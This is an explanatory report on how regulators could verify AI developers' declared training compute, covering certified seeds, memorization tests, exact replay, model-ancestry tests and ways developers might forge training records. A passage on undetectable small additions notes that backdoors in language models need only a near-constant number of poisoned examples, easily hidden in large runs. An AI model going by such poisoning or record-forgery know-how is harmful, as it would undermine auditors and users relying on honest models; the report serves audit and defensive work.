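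Saving more checkpoints shortens the segments between them, so each check takes less computation. Five segments make up 28 per cent of a run with 18 segments, but 0.5 per cent of a run with 1,000. More checkpoints also need more storage. If a checkpoint holds three 4-byte numbers per weight (the weight itself and two running averages that a common training method keeps), one checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take 840 terabytes.

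A developer could avoid keeping all of this by submitting hashes during training. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single hash, places it in a ledger, and then stores only the segments drawn for checking. The hash must be submitted before the segments are drawn, because a developer that knew which segments the verifier would choose could make only those segments genuine.

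### A seed calculated from the data

To make a record unique, Choi and colleagues don't let the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Training software normally sets both with a seed, a number from which a program generates a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed and program always produce the same series. If a developer could pick its own seed, or claim that any set of weights was random, it could fit the training history to a model it already had.

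Their certified seed comes from the dataset itself:

1. The developer hashes each data point.
2. It joins the hashes together in order and adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing.
3. It hashes the result, which gives the seed.
4. A publicly known program turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data.

In symbols, for data points d₁ to dₐ, a hash function H and the developer's chosen number r, the seed is

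s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Changing one bit of one data point changes its hash and therefore the seed. The new seed gives different starting weights and a data order that looks random compared with the old one. Suppose a developer's training data includes texts about hacking, and the developer later wants to submit a version without them. Removing even one document would change the order of all the others, so the cleaned dataset would not match the checkpoints. Retraining on the cleaned data would produce a different model.

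The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. A dishonest developer could also use it to try about 4.3 billion data orders in search of a convenient one, but this doesn't help much because even 100 data points can be arranged in about 10^158 ways.

The seed also prevents a developer from designing data to push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer would need to know the weights when the model reaches that data, but it must fix the whole dataset before it can calculate the starting weights. The last data points in the order become the validation set, so the developer can't choose an easy set.

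To catch the developer with the hidden run of 8e24 FLOP, the verifier calculates the starting weights from the dataset and compares them with the first checkpoint in the record. Weights from an earlier run won't match. Jia and colleagues had relied on a statistical test of whether the starting weights looked random. On their small models, the test detected training after an average of one to seven steps, but Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose to stop a deliberate forger.

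Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding another random start that leads to the same weights would take an impractical number of attempts. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. Each model therefore has an enormous number of equivalent versions with different weights, and training from a random start is equally likely to reach any of them. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach the same solution from every start. It also assumes that the equivalent versions lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave for others to examine.

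The seed doesn't rule out undeclared extra training, since a developer could follow the certified order and mix in other data. The seed also has to be in place before the run begins, so a regulator can't apply it to a model that already exists. Neither the European rules nor the American state laws appear to require it. Developers could still use certain kinds of data at certain stages of training, because the program that sets the order can follow a randomised plan.

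### What the model has just memorized

The verifier still needs to know whether the developer followed the certified order. They could check this for a few segments by retraining them. Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. It relies on models' tendency to fit recent training data slightly too well.

For a data point d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

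M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

A positive value means that the model predicts d better than comparable text it has never seen. The change across segment i is

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints before and after the segment. Suppose that before the segment the model has a loss of 3.00 on the validation set and 3.01 on d, so M is −0.01. Afterwards, the losses are 2.98 and 2.90, and M is 0.08. The change is 0.09. Subtracting the validation loss removes the general improvement that comes from more training, which would otherwise make every text look more familiar over time.

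A single text is weak evidence, because some texts are easier than others. The verifier therefore samples many texts from the segment and counts how many have a larger ΔM than the median for the whole training set. If the model did not train on this segment's data just before the checkpoint, about half of the sampled texts should be above that median. In a sample of 1,000, a count of 560 or more would then occur by chance less than once in 10,000 samples.

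In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of the data from each segment between checkpoints was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment, then gradually faded. The pattern disappeared when they tested the same checkpoints against a different random order of the data. It also appeared in a run that went through the data twice, with a new order each time.

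The tests also covered Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the checkpoints and exact data order. The effect was clearer in the larger models, and was often visible in a 1 per cent sample of the data and sometimes in 0.1 per cent. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the effect barely separated each checkpoint's own data from other text, but it was still clear in the largest model.

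The GPT-2 run took about 6.5e18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the European threshold, and nobody appears to have repeated these tests on a frontier model. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their own test of data order on Pythia and got far stronger results from the 6.9-billion-parameter model than from those with 1.4 billion or fewer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked how a 1-billion-parameter model forgot individual batches during training, and also found some support for the fading. Both studies are mild evidence that a large model's memory of recent data would be strong enough to test, but neither measured the jump between checkpoints that Choi and colleagues use.

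Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) object in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that models may not always overfit temporarily in this way. The effect can help show whether the developer skipped any of the declared texts, but it can't reveal training on texts that the verifier doesn't have.

### What the checks cost

Choi and colleagues estimate that the seed and memorization tests use 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For each segment, the verifier runs a 1 per cent sample of its data through the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment. It also runs similar amounts of validation text and of training text from other segments through the later checkpoint. That makes four passes over 1 per cent of the data. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a full training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent. Hashing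 the dataset adds very little compute.

For the 70-billion-parameter model with a declared 6.3e24 FLOP, the tests that don't involve retraining would take about 8.4e22 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 59,000 hours on an H100 chip, or roughly $120,000 at $2 an hour. If the record has 1,000 segments, retraining 5 of them would add 0.5 per cent of the original compute, while retraining 300 to find fraud affecting 1 per cent of them would add 30 per cent.

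A regulator could check every model near the threshold at the smaller figure and would have a good chance of catching a developer that falsified much of its record. It would probably use the larger figure only for developers it already had reason to suspect.

### Why two chips give different weights

Rounding prevents honest training from always giving exactly the same weights, so the retraining check needs a tolerance. If the weights always matched, the verifier could compare hashes instead, and the check would be much more precise. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

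A chip splits each sum among thousands of small processors. Different types of chip split it differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which the numbers are added. Software settings can make training repeatable on one type of chip, but two types will still give different results.

Srivastava and colleagues trained models with 64-bit numbers and rounded the result of each operation in the network to 32 bits. Rounding removes most of the differences between chips' results, which start in the last few digits. Occasionally, a value falls so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier copies the developer's choice in the doubtful cases.

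With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights. The researchers trained a 23-million-parameter image model from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up less than 1/140 of the storage needed to save the weights at every step.

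Exact repetition also makes it easy to locate a discrepancy. In this scheme, the verifier repeats the whole run and compares its hashes with the developer's. It checks the middle of the run first, then the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, it needs about 10 comparisons to find the segment where the two runs first differ. A regulator that couldn't repeat the whole run could presumably use the log to replay only a sample of segments.

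The log would still be far too large for a frontier model. For GPT-2, it took up at least 18 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500,000 terabytes, and larger models would produce more per token. Srivastava and colleagues call storage their main limitation. They also found that the verifier used at most a few dozen of the logged decisions per step, so predicting which ones matter could make the log much smaller. They had not adapted the method to training spread over many chips.

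### Exact replay on larger models

Another solution is to force every chip to add numbers in the same order, which removes the need for a log. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library of operations that does this and measured about 60 per cent overhead for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100 chip.

The company Gensyn then used the library for a complete pre-training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can replay its training one step at a time on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and the result should match the published run to the last bit. The team also had to make the data order independent of the number of chips, because in standard software the order changes with that number. The release includes the full pre-training dataset and a checkpoint every 100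 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps and together cover the run.

This is the strongest demonstration so far that exact replay can work outside a small experiment. But Gensyn designed its model for auditing from the start and published everything. A commercial developer would have to accept slower training and rebuild much of its software, and would want to keep its data and weights secret.

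*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces the verifier's work by recording a small fingerprint of the weights at every training step. The software makes the fingerprint by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. It links the fingerprints and hashes of the data in a signed chain, and occasionally replays a randomly chosen step. A false update must either change the fingerprint or alter so many weights that a replay is likely to expose it. In a run with 2 billion parameters, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

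The fingerprints come from a program running on the developer's own machines. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for academic leaderboards, the use they had in mind, but it is risky when the developer could face a large fine or has a government's help.

### The hardware a verifier needs

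A regulator would still need more than an office computer to check a large model. Choi and colleagues say the verifier must have hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run, though the results need not match exactly. The verifier's cluster can be smaller than the developer's. If the 70-billion-parameter model's run is divided into 1,000 segments, each takes 6.3e21 FLOP, which 256 H100 chips could perform in about 17 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Five segments would take less than four days.

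Checking a record is harder if the developer uses chips that nobody else can buy, such as ones it designed itself. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints much closer together. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints and repeat the request until a segment was small enough for the verifier to check on its own. Nobody has tested how well this works against a dishonest developer.

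For agreements between rival states, Scher and Thiergart propose replaying parts of the record in a data centre that both sides trust. They say this could verify practically all properties of a run, including the model's design and settings. It would also limit who sees the developer's data and weights.

### Training on data that doesn't exist yet

Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for the certified seed. The developer must hash the dataset before training starts, but can't do so when the model generates the data during training. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or to methods that train several models together.

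One version of the check is for developers that receive their data in instalments. The developer calculates a new seed for each instalment and continues training. The seed works only if the developer has to choose the data without knowing the weights. Treating each batch of the model's answers as an instalment wouldn't restore this protection, because the developer would already know the weights when it chose which answers to include.

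A verifier could still try to replay a segment of reinforcement learning from a saved checkpoint. It would have to regenerate the model's answers as well as repeat the training on them, or trust the developer's account of where the answers came from. Rounding errors cause more trouble here, because a tiny difference in the weights can change one token of an answer and so change everything the model writes after it.

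For a model like DeepSeek's R1, the seed could in principle have covered most of the compute, because pre-training still took the largest share. If reasoning training comes to use most of the compute, a developer could hide a large amount there, because the seed doesn't cover that stage.

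## How would undeclared extra training be found?

A developer that declares 15 trillion tokens and trains on 24 trillion can hand over a record in which every declared token was really used in training. The memorization test would find traces of the declared data in each checkpoint, just as it would with an honest record. The verifier would need samples of the other 9 trillion tokens to find them this way, and the developer hasn't supplied any.

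A verifier could still test texts it had particular reason to suspect, such as manuals on breaking into computers. This wouldn't help if the hidden data were ordinary web pages. Undeclared repeats of the declared data might be easier to find, because the verifier has those texts. An extra pass should strengthen the model's memorization of them at a point when, according to the record, it was training on other data. Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

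### Two traces of extra data

A verifier can look for two traces of extra training without knowing what data was used. The weights usually move further in the affected segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, than in neighbouring segments. Retraining that segment on the declared data alone also produces different weights from the ones reported.

Choi and colleagues looked for both traces in their GPT-2 model, whose record has 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They added undeclared data to the first, tenth or last segment. One version added 50 per cent more text from the same web collection, and another added 5 per cent more data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and compared the results with an honest record.

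The memorization test, run on 1 per cent of the data, showed no difference between the honest and false records, but the plot of weight changes had a suspicious spike at the altered segments. Retraining also exposed the additions, because the reported checkpoint was further from the retrained one than repeated honest runs were from each other.

These additions were small compared with the whole run. Half a segment of extra text in a record of 18 segments makes the true total 2.8 per cent higher than the declared total (k = 1.028). The 5 per cent of code gives a k of about 1.003.

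In the second experiment, Choi and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and added much less text. They added 1/32 more text from the same source to the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment, with five random seeds. Retraining again distinguished the false segments from honest ones, but they report a suspicious spike in the weight changes only at the 72nd segment, in the middle of training.

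A weaker signal is unsurprising with so little extra data. The weights' distance from their starting point would grow with the square root of the number of training steps if each step moved them in an unrelated direction, and in proportion to the number of steps if every step moved them in the same direction. As a rough guide, 50 per cent more training would therefore move the weights 22 to 50 per cent further, while one thirty-second more would move them only 1.5 to 3 per cent further. A spike is also harder to spot at the start or end of a run, probably because the learning rate usually rises at the start and falls towards the end, so even honestly reported segments there differ from their neighbours.

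The retraining check can detect smaller additions when honest repeats agree more closely. *OVIG* tries to improve on the single distance that Choi and colleagues measure, which can hide a large change in a few weights. It compares the gradients (the adjustments that the backward pass calculates for each weight) at the reported and retrained checkpoints, and looks at the whole range of differences. In honest repeats on ten types of chip, the method wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of the training steps it checked. It also caught every deviation tested, including skipped data and tampered inputs, in some cases over segments of 2,000 steps. The tests did not include a large amount of undeclared extra data, and the largest language model tested had 4 billion parameters.

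### Finding 9 trillion hidden tokens

Suppose the record of the 70-billion-parameter model has 1,000 segments, each with 15 billion declared tokens. The developer actually trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of the declared 15 trillion, so k is 1.6. The table shows how the evidence changes with the number of segments the extra 9 trillion tokens are spread across. Its values hold if the distance moved grows with the square root of the number of tokens and if retraining a false segment always exposes it.

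| False segments | Data in each, relative to the declaration | Distance moved, relative to an honest segment | Chance that 5 random checks find one | Chance that 30 find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 7 times | 2.6 times | 41% | 96% |
| 10 | 61 times | 8 times | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 601 times | 25 times | 0.5% | 3% |

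In the first row, no segment stands out, because the weights moved too far in every segment by the same factor. But retraining one randomly chosen segment should be enough to expose the discrepancy. It would also show how far the declared data moves the weights, and so whether the distances in the rest of the record are too large.

In the last two rows, the verifier has to rely on the weight changes. But the weights would have moved many times further in these segments than in neighbouring ones, and the altered GPT-2 segments stood out even though they used at most 50 per cent more data.

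Both methods work fairly well in the middle rows. With 100 false segments, each moves more than twice as far as a genuine one, and 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

The same reasoning gives a rough lower limit on the k that a verifier can detect. Suppose the weight changes reliably reveal any segment with more than 50 per cent extra data, as they did for GPT-2. A record that passes then has at most 50 per cent extra in any segment, so its k can't reach 1.6. A k of 1.2 would require at least 40 per cent of the segments to be false, and five random checks would find at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. A k of 1.04, which was enough to take the developer that declared 9.7e24 FLOP over the European threshold, would require at least 8 per cent to be false. Five checks would find at least one of those only 34 per cent of the time, but 30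 checks would do so 92 per cent of the time.

Skipping some of the declared data could make the movement look normal again. But skipping data also reduces the compute used, so a developer that skipped as much as it added would have reported the correct total.

This is a good argument for replaying segments, but nobody has tested it on a large run. Choi and colleagues altered one segment at a time in small models, and they did not establish how unusual a weight change must be before the verifier retrains the segment. In a frontier run, an honest segment might stand out because the developer changed the data mixture or moved to longer texts. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might disguise a large change by declaring false settings, though they don't know whether this is possible without harming the model. Retraining with the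 declared settings should reveal this, but only if the verifier picks that segment.

### Additions too small to find

Choi and colleagues admit that their checks would not detect a modest amount of data added to a small number of segments. If 10 of the 1,000 segments each contained 50 per cent more data than declared, random checks would probably miss them, and the extra change in the weights might not stand out in a model whose weight changes vary a lot.

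Hidden training of this size hardly matters for a compute threshold. Training on the 75 billion hidden tokens took about 3.2e22 FLOP. That is 0.5 per cent of the declared 6.3e24 FLOP, and the Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by 30 per cent. Only a developer already extremely close to the threshold could cross it with an addition this small.

The gap is much more serious if the verifier wants to know what the data contained. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and it takes very little data to create one. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, cite research in which altering 0.01 per cent of a set of captioned images made a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. For language models, Liu and Sharma cite research by Souly and colleagues (2025), which found that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly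 constant regardless of the size of the training run. The examples are therefore much easier to hide in a large run. Copyright is similar, since a single book could lead to a lawsuit but would add almost nothing to the compute total. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect either problem.

A record with an entry for every training step would make undeclared training easier to detect. In the chain of fingerprints that Liu and Sharma use, an undeclared step between two entries would cause a mismatch. Extra data within a declared step would leave the chain intact, but replaying that step would give a different result.

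In one experiment, researchers inserted undeclared text evenly through training runs and replayed 1 per cent of the steps. When they inserted as much text as earlier research had found sufficient for a backdoor, the replays detected it almost every time. A memorization-based check was unreliable. The replay result depends on the assumption that the developer can't alter the software, and on how many steps are misreported. If only 10 are, replaying each step with a 1 per cent probability would find at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time.

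### Training before the record begins

Neither the weight-change check nor the retraining check can reveal a run that came before the first recorded checkpoint. The developer described earlier, who hid a run of 8e24 FLOP, would pass both checks.

A certified seed would expose that run, because the first checkpoint wouldn't match the starting weights generated from the seed. The verifier doesn't need to find the earlier model or know what data it was trained on. If a record fails this comparison, Choi and colleagues would reject it without running the other tests.

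A model that already exists may have no certified seed. The verifier can then only check whether the starting weights look random, as Chan and colleagues suggest for a similar problem. They propose a public trust that would license training data to AI companies, and they want to catch any company that trains on its own private data before using the trust's. They also point out that no method of choosing which segments to retrain had a formal guarantee of security.

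A simpler check, which catches only obvious cases, is to measure the loss of the first checkpoint. A model with random weights gives roughly the same probability to every token, so its loss should be about the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. If the first checkpoint of such a model has a loss of 3, it must already have had a great deal of training. A loss near 10.8 is weaker evidence that the weights are random, because deliberately chosen weights could also produce it.

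A developer can also declare that it started from an earlier model. The verifier then also needs the record of the earlier run, or a compute figure for it that someone else has already checked. Otherwise the developer could use most of its compute in the earlier run, which nobody would have examined.

### Two runs presented as one

A record can also begin with proper random weights and switch to a different run later. Suppose the first 500 segments come from one run and the last 500 from another, and each half of the record covers 7.5 trillion declared tokens. If the second run had already used 16.5 trillion tokens before it appears in the record, the final model took 24 trillion tokens to train. The record shows 15 trillion, so k is again 1.6. Only the segment where the runs meet is false, and checking five segments at random would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including it.

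Choi and colleagues simulated such a record by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. Separate runs usually produce weights that are far apart, so the distance between the checkpoints before and after the switch was much larger than between other consecutive checkpoints. A verifier that retrained from the checkpoint before the switch would not arrive at the reported checkpoint after it.

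A model's memory of older training data gives a second sign. This memory normally fades gradually, so a checkpoint from an honestly reported run still shows some trace of texts from several segments earlier. In the joined record, the memory stopped abruptly at the switch, because the second model had never trained on the first run's recent data. The verifier can see this without retraining, but has to test each segment's data on several later checkpoints. The estimate that the basic tests use 1.3 per cent of the original compute doesn't include this extra testing.

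The two signs are more useful together than separately. In another experiment, some of the reported checkpoints were made by mathematically blending two real ones, not by training. Their validation loss looked normal, and such blends can avoid a single large jump in the weights. But they lacked the usual memorization of the data supposedly just used in training, and a 1 per cent sample was enough to detect this. Choi and colleagues found the same in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

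*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the verifier must examine the training code. Code that a developer describes as training might write precomputed values into the weights without training on anything. Replaying such code would reproduce the reported checkpoint, so a successful replay is convincing only if the program performs real training steps.

### Training after the last checkpoint

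A developer could instead submit an honest record of one model and then train that model further before selling it. In Choi and colleagues' procedure, the verifier first checks that the record ends in the weights of the model under investigation. The verifier also has to make sure that customers are using those weights.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving the cloud company a hash of the final weights if the developer rents its computers. The company would refuse to run a model with a different hash and would report the mismatch. This won't work for a developer with its own data centres, but the verifier could send the public service a secret set of unusual questions and compare the probabilities it gives with those from the checked model. Companies sometimes add noise to a model's outputs to make copying harder, and the verifier would have to know how they do it.

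Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not how much compute the change took. An honest developer may have made a small safety update since it submitted the record, so a verifier that found a change would ask for a record of the later training and check it in the same way.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

A verifier that suspects a developer started from a particular earlier model can compare the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models began from separate random weights.

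The tests use the order of the units inside each layer. A unit combines the layer's inputs into one number, and units can swap places without changing the model's answers. If two models began from separate random weights, unit 12 of one has no special connection with unit 12 of the other. But if one model descends from the other, the units normally keep their places, even after a lot more training.

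For each layer, the test pairs every unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity. It then measures how closely the positions of the paired units agree. If the models are unrelated, any agreement is due to chance, so the test can calculate exactly how unlikely the observed agreement would be. It then combines the results from all the layers.

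Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama design. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the two most sensitive versions of the test, the probability of such a result by chance was too small for the computer to represent. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

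One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Llama 2 had already been trained on about 2 trillion. If a developer declared only the later 750 billion tokens of such a model, k would be about 3.7. Llemma's developers did not do this, but the result shows that the test can find inherited weights after a large amount of further training.

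The tests seem unlikely to lead to false accusations. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data orders. The tests gave no clear sign that the models were related at any of the four stages checked, up to 18 billion tokens. Comparing models' predictions was much less reliable, since one Llama 2 descendant's predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of some unrelated models did.

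The exact version of the test fails if someone has reordered the units. A second version handles this by matching the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of weights. Any harmless reordering would change both sets together, so if the models are related, the two matchings should agree. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it still found the relationship after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance.

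*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes a simpler fingerprint. It measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the pattern across two models. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the correlation between the two patterns is roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and above 0.9 for related ones. A regulator that might have to defend its decision in court would probably prefer a test that gives an exact probability.

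Some fingerprints also fail to separate shared ancestry from similar training data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) took related and unrelated models and trained them further on children's stories or computer code. Several existing methods mostly responded to how similar the data was, while the paper's own fingerprint, based on traces of the random starting weights, identified the true descendants. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also warns that existing methods can fail to distinguish models in many cases.

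If a company suspects that a rival built on its model but can't access the rival's weights, it could use the test of data order by Kuditipudi and colleagues, described earlier. The test needs only the probabilities that the suspect model gives to texts. If the company doesn't want to publish its training data, it could disclose just part of the order, such as the sequence of its Wikipedia articles, so that someone else could check the result.

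A positive result from Zhu and colleagues' tests shows that two models are related, but not how much compute went into their shared ancestor. It also doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third, so the verifier would still need dates and training records. The tests would miss a hidden teacher model, because a model that learned from another model's answers started from its own random weights and so counts as independent.

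The main practical difficulty is obtaining the earlier model. A verifier can compare a new model with published ones and with any that the developer has submitted before, but not with one that the developer has kept secret. In that case, the verifier would need either certified starting weights or evidence that the secret run took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that ruling out large undeclared uses of computers would also limit the compute that a developer could spend on producing a false record.

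## How would claimed training that never happened be found?

Claimed training that never happened is easier to test for than hidden training, because the verifier has every text the developer says it used. If the developer never trained the model on one of those texts, the model should predict that text no better than other text outside its training data.

A test for over-reporting has to detect any true total below a fraction c of the declared one. The data-order check is too lenient for this, because a segment passes if clearly more than half of its texts gained more in memorization than the typical training text. Suppose 90 per cent of the texts a model has just trained on exceed that typical gain, and 50 per cent of other texts do. If the developer skipped half of the segment, 70 per cent of its texts would exceed the typical gain, and the segment would still pass.

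### An upper limit on the skipped share

Choi and colleagues therefore look at the texts with the lowest ΔM, the change in memorization across the segment. Texts that the model trained on during the segment rarely have a very low ΔM, while skipped texts should have ΔM values similar to those of the validation set.

The verifier calculates the gains of some validation texts and finds the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. It then takes a random sample of the texts that the developer claims to have used in the segment. Call the share of these below the cut-off F, and the share of validation texts below it v, which here is 10 per cent. The test result is

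λ = F ÷ v

Let s be the share of the segment that the developer skipped, and h the share of genuinely used texts that fall below the cut-off anyway. The sample is a mixture of used and skipped texts, so

F = (1 − s) × h + s × v

The first term can't be negative, which means that F is at least s × v. Dividing by v gives

s ≤ F ÷ v = λ

The skipped share therefore cannot exceed λ. Suppose that 1 per cent of used texts and 10 per cent of unseen texts fall below the cut-off. If the developer skipped nothing, λ is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. If it skipped half of the segment, F is half of 1 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or 5.5 per cent, so λ is 5.5 ÷ 10, or 0.55.

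| Share skipped | Claimed texts below the cut-off | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.145 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 9.55% | 0.955 |

The test adds almost nothing to the verifier's costs, because it uses losses that the verifier has already calculated to check the data order.

### Why a high λ isn't proof

A λ of 0.55 doesn't show that the developer skipped any training, because an honest record could give the same value if the model memorizes so weakly that 5.5 per cent of its genuine training texts fall below the cut-off. The verifier can clear a segment if its λ is low, but a high λ is only a reason to retrain the segment.

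Retraining one segment would also help the verifier check the next. If the verifier trained a segment on all of the declared data and measured λ for the result, it would know λ₀, the value that honest training gives. It could then estimate the skipped share in similar segments as (λ − λ₀) ÷ (1 − λ₀). If λ₀ is 0.1 and λ is 0.55, the skipped share is one half. Choi and colleagues don't propose this step, and λ₀ would probably change as the learning rate fell.

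The test does not have to use the lowest tenth. Choi and colleagues recommend a share well below one half and suggest repeating the test with several shares to see whether the answer changes. A cut-off at the lowest half would include many more texts that were actually used, and so give a looser limit.

The limit also depends on skipped texts behaving like validation texts. A developer that could write its list of data after training might evade the limit by measuring the gains of a large pool of unused texts and claiming to have trained on only those that happened to score well. The certified seed prevents this by fixing the dataset in advance.

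### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues simulated skipped training in their GPT-2 model by leaving out 0, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data. They calculated λ from 1 per cent of the training data and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. λ was low for complete segments and consistently distinguished them from incomplete ones, even when only a small share of the data was missing. When half of the data was missing, the gains formed two separate clusters, one for the texts the model had trained on and one for the rest.

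A 1 per cent sample can be enough because a segment contains so many texts. In a sample of 5,000, an honest developer with the percentages in the table would have about 50 texts below the cut-off, give or take 7. That variation moves λ by only about 0.014, while skipping 5 per cent of the data raises it by 0.045.

The researchers didn't retrain the segments with missing data. They inferred from their experiment with 50 per cent extra data that retraining would confirm the fraud. That inference is reasonable if a developer skipped half of a segment, but weaker if it skipped 5 per cent.

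For the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, λ was too high in honest segments to be a useful limit, but it was tight for the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When Choi and colleagues widened the gap between checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter model, λ rose, probably because the model had more time to forget the texts at the start of the segment. With 5,000 training steps between checkpoints, five times the usual gap, λ was still only about 0.05.

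If a verifier finds a λ of 0.05 in every segment of a record that declares 15 trillion tokens, the developer must have used at least 14.25 trillion of them. That would meet a c of 0.95 and be a more accurate estimate than a verifier could get from the finished model alone.

Such a low value would be harder to get at the end of a run, when the learning rate is small and memorization is weaker. Safety training, which a developer may most want to skip, also comes late. Choi and colleagues tested only pre-training.

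These later stages can instead be checked by replaying part of the work. The replay method in *OVIG* is for a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor could save money by dropping part of each batch or reusing old updates instead of calculating new ones, and the method detected both shortcuts in every test.

The same paper reports that the memorization-based method of Choi and colleagues failed in at least one setting. But the attack there was a small change to the updates, designed to alter a few of the model's predictions, so the failure doesn't show that λ misses skipped data.

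### Invented checkpoints

A developer may go further and invent whole checkpoints for training that it never did. The simplest method is the blending described earlier, which combines two real checkpoints, A and B:

invented checkpoint = (1 − a) × A + a × B

As a rises from 0 to 1, the weights move from A to B. Choi and colleagues blended GPT-2's fifth checkpoint with its last, and the 67th checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with its 80th. They chose values of a that kept the validation loss looking normal, but the blends lacked the usual peak in memorization of the data that supposedly produced them. That data should behave like skipped data, with a λ near 1.

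A developer could create the missing peak by briefly training each blended checkpoint on the segment's data. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect it to move the weights a long way, which might show up when the verifier compares the distances between checkpoints.

Model thieves have to invent checkpoints too. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, describe several forgeries besides blending:

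- **Training towards the answer.** The forger starts from random weights and adds a term to the loss that pulls them towards the stolen model. They arrive much sooner than in honest training.
- **Tiny steps.** The forger invents checkpoints so close together that the gaps look like rounding errors, and declares a learning rate close to zero. Replaying any data then leaves the weights almost where they were, within the verifier's tolerance.
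- **Training backwards.** The forger starts with the stolen model, damages it gradually with wrongly labelled data until it is close to random weights, and reports the checkpoints in reverse order.

The tiny steps defeated the early replay schemes, which only checked that the gap between the reported and replayed checkpoints was within a fixed tolerance. Tiny steps should fail the retraining check that Choi and colleagues use, because it divides that gap by the average distance the two sets of weights moved. If the reported weights moved by 0.01 and the replayed weights didn't move, the gap is 0.01 and the average distance is 0.005. The error is then 2, compared with perhaps 0.05 for an honest segment. Training towards the answer is harder to catch by replay, because the declared program does produce the checkpoints. The verifier has to find the extra term in the code.

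Chang and colleagues assume that a forger wants to spend less than honest training would cost, which is realistic for a developer that overstates its training to save money. Their defence doesn't need the training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would take the model from one reported checkpoint to the next, trains new models on it, and measures their accuracy. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record produces the most accurate new models. A regulator usually has only one record, so it can't make this comparison. The experiments also used classical image-scale networks rather than large language models.

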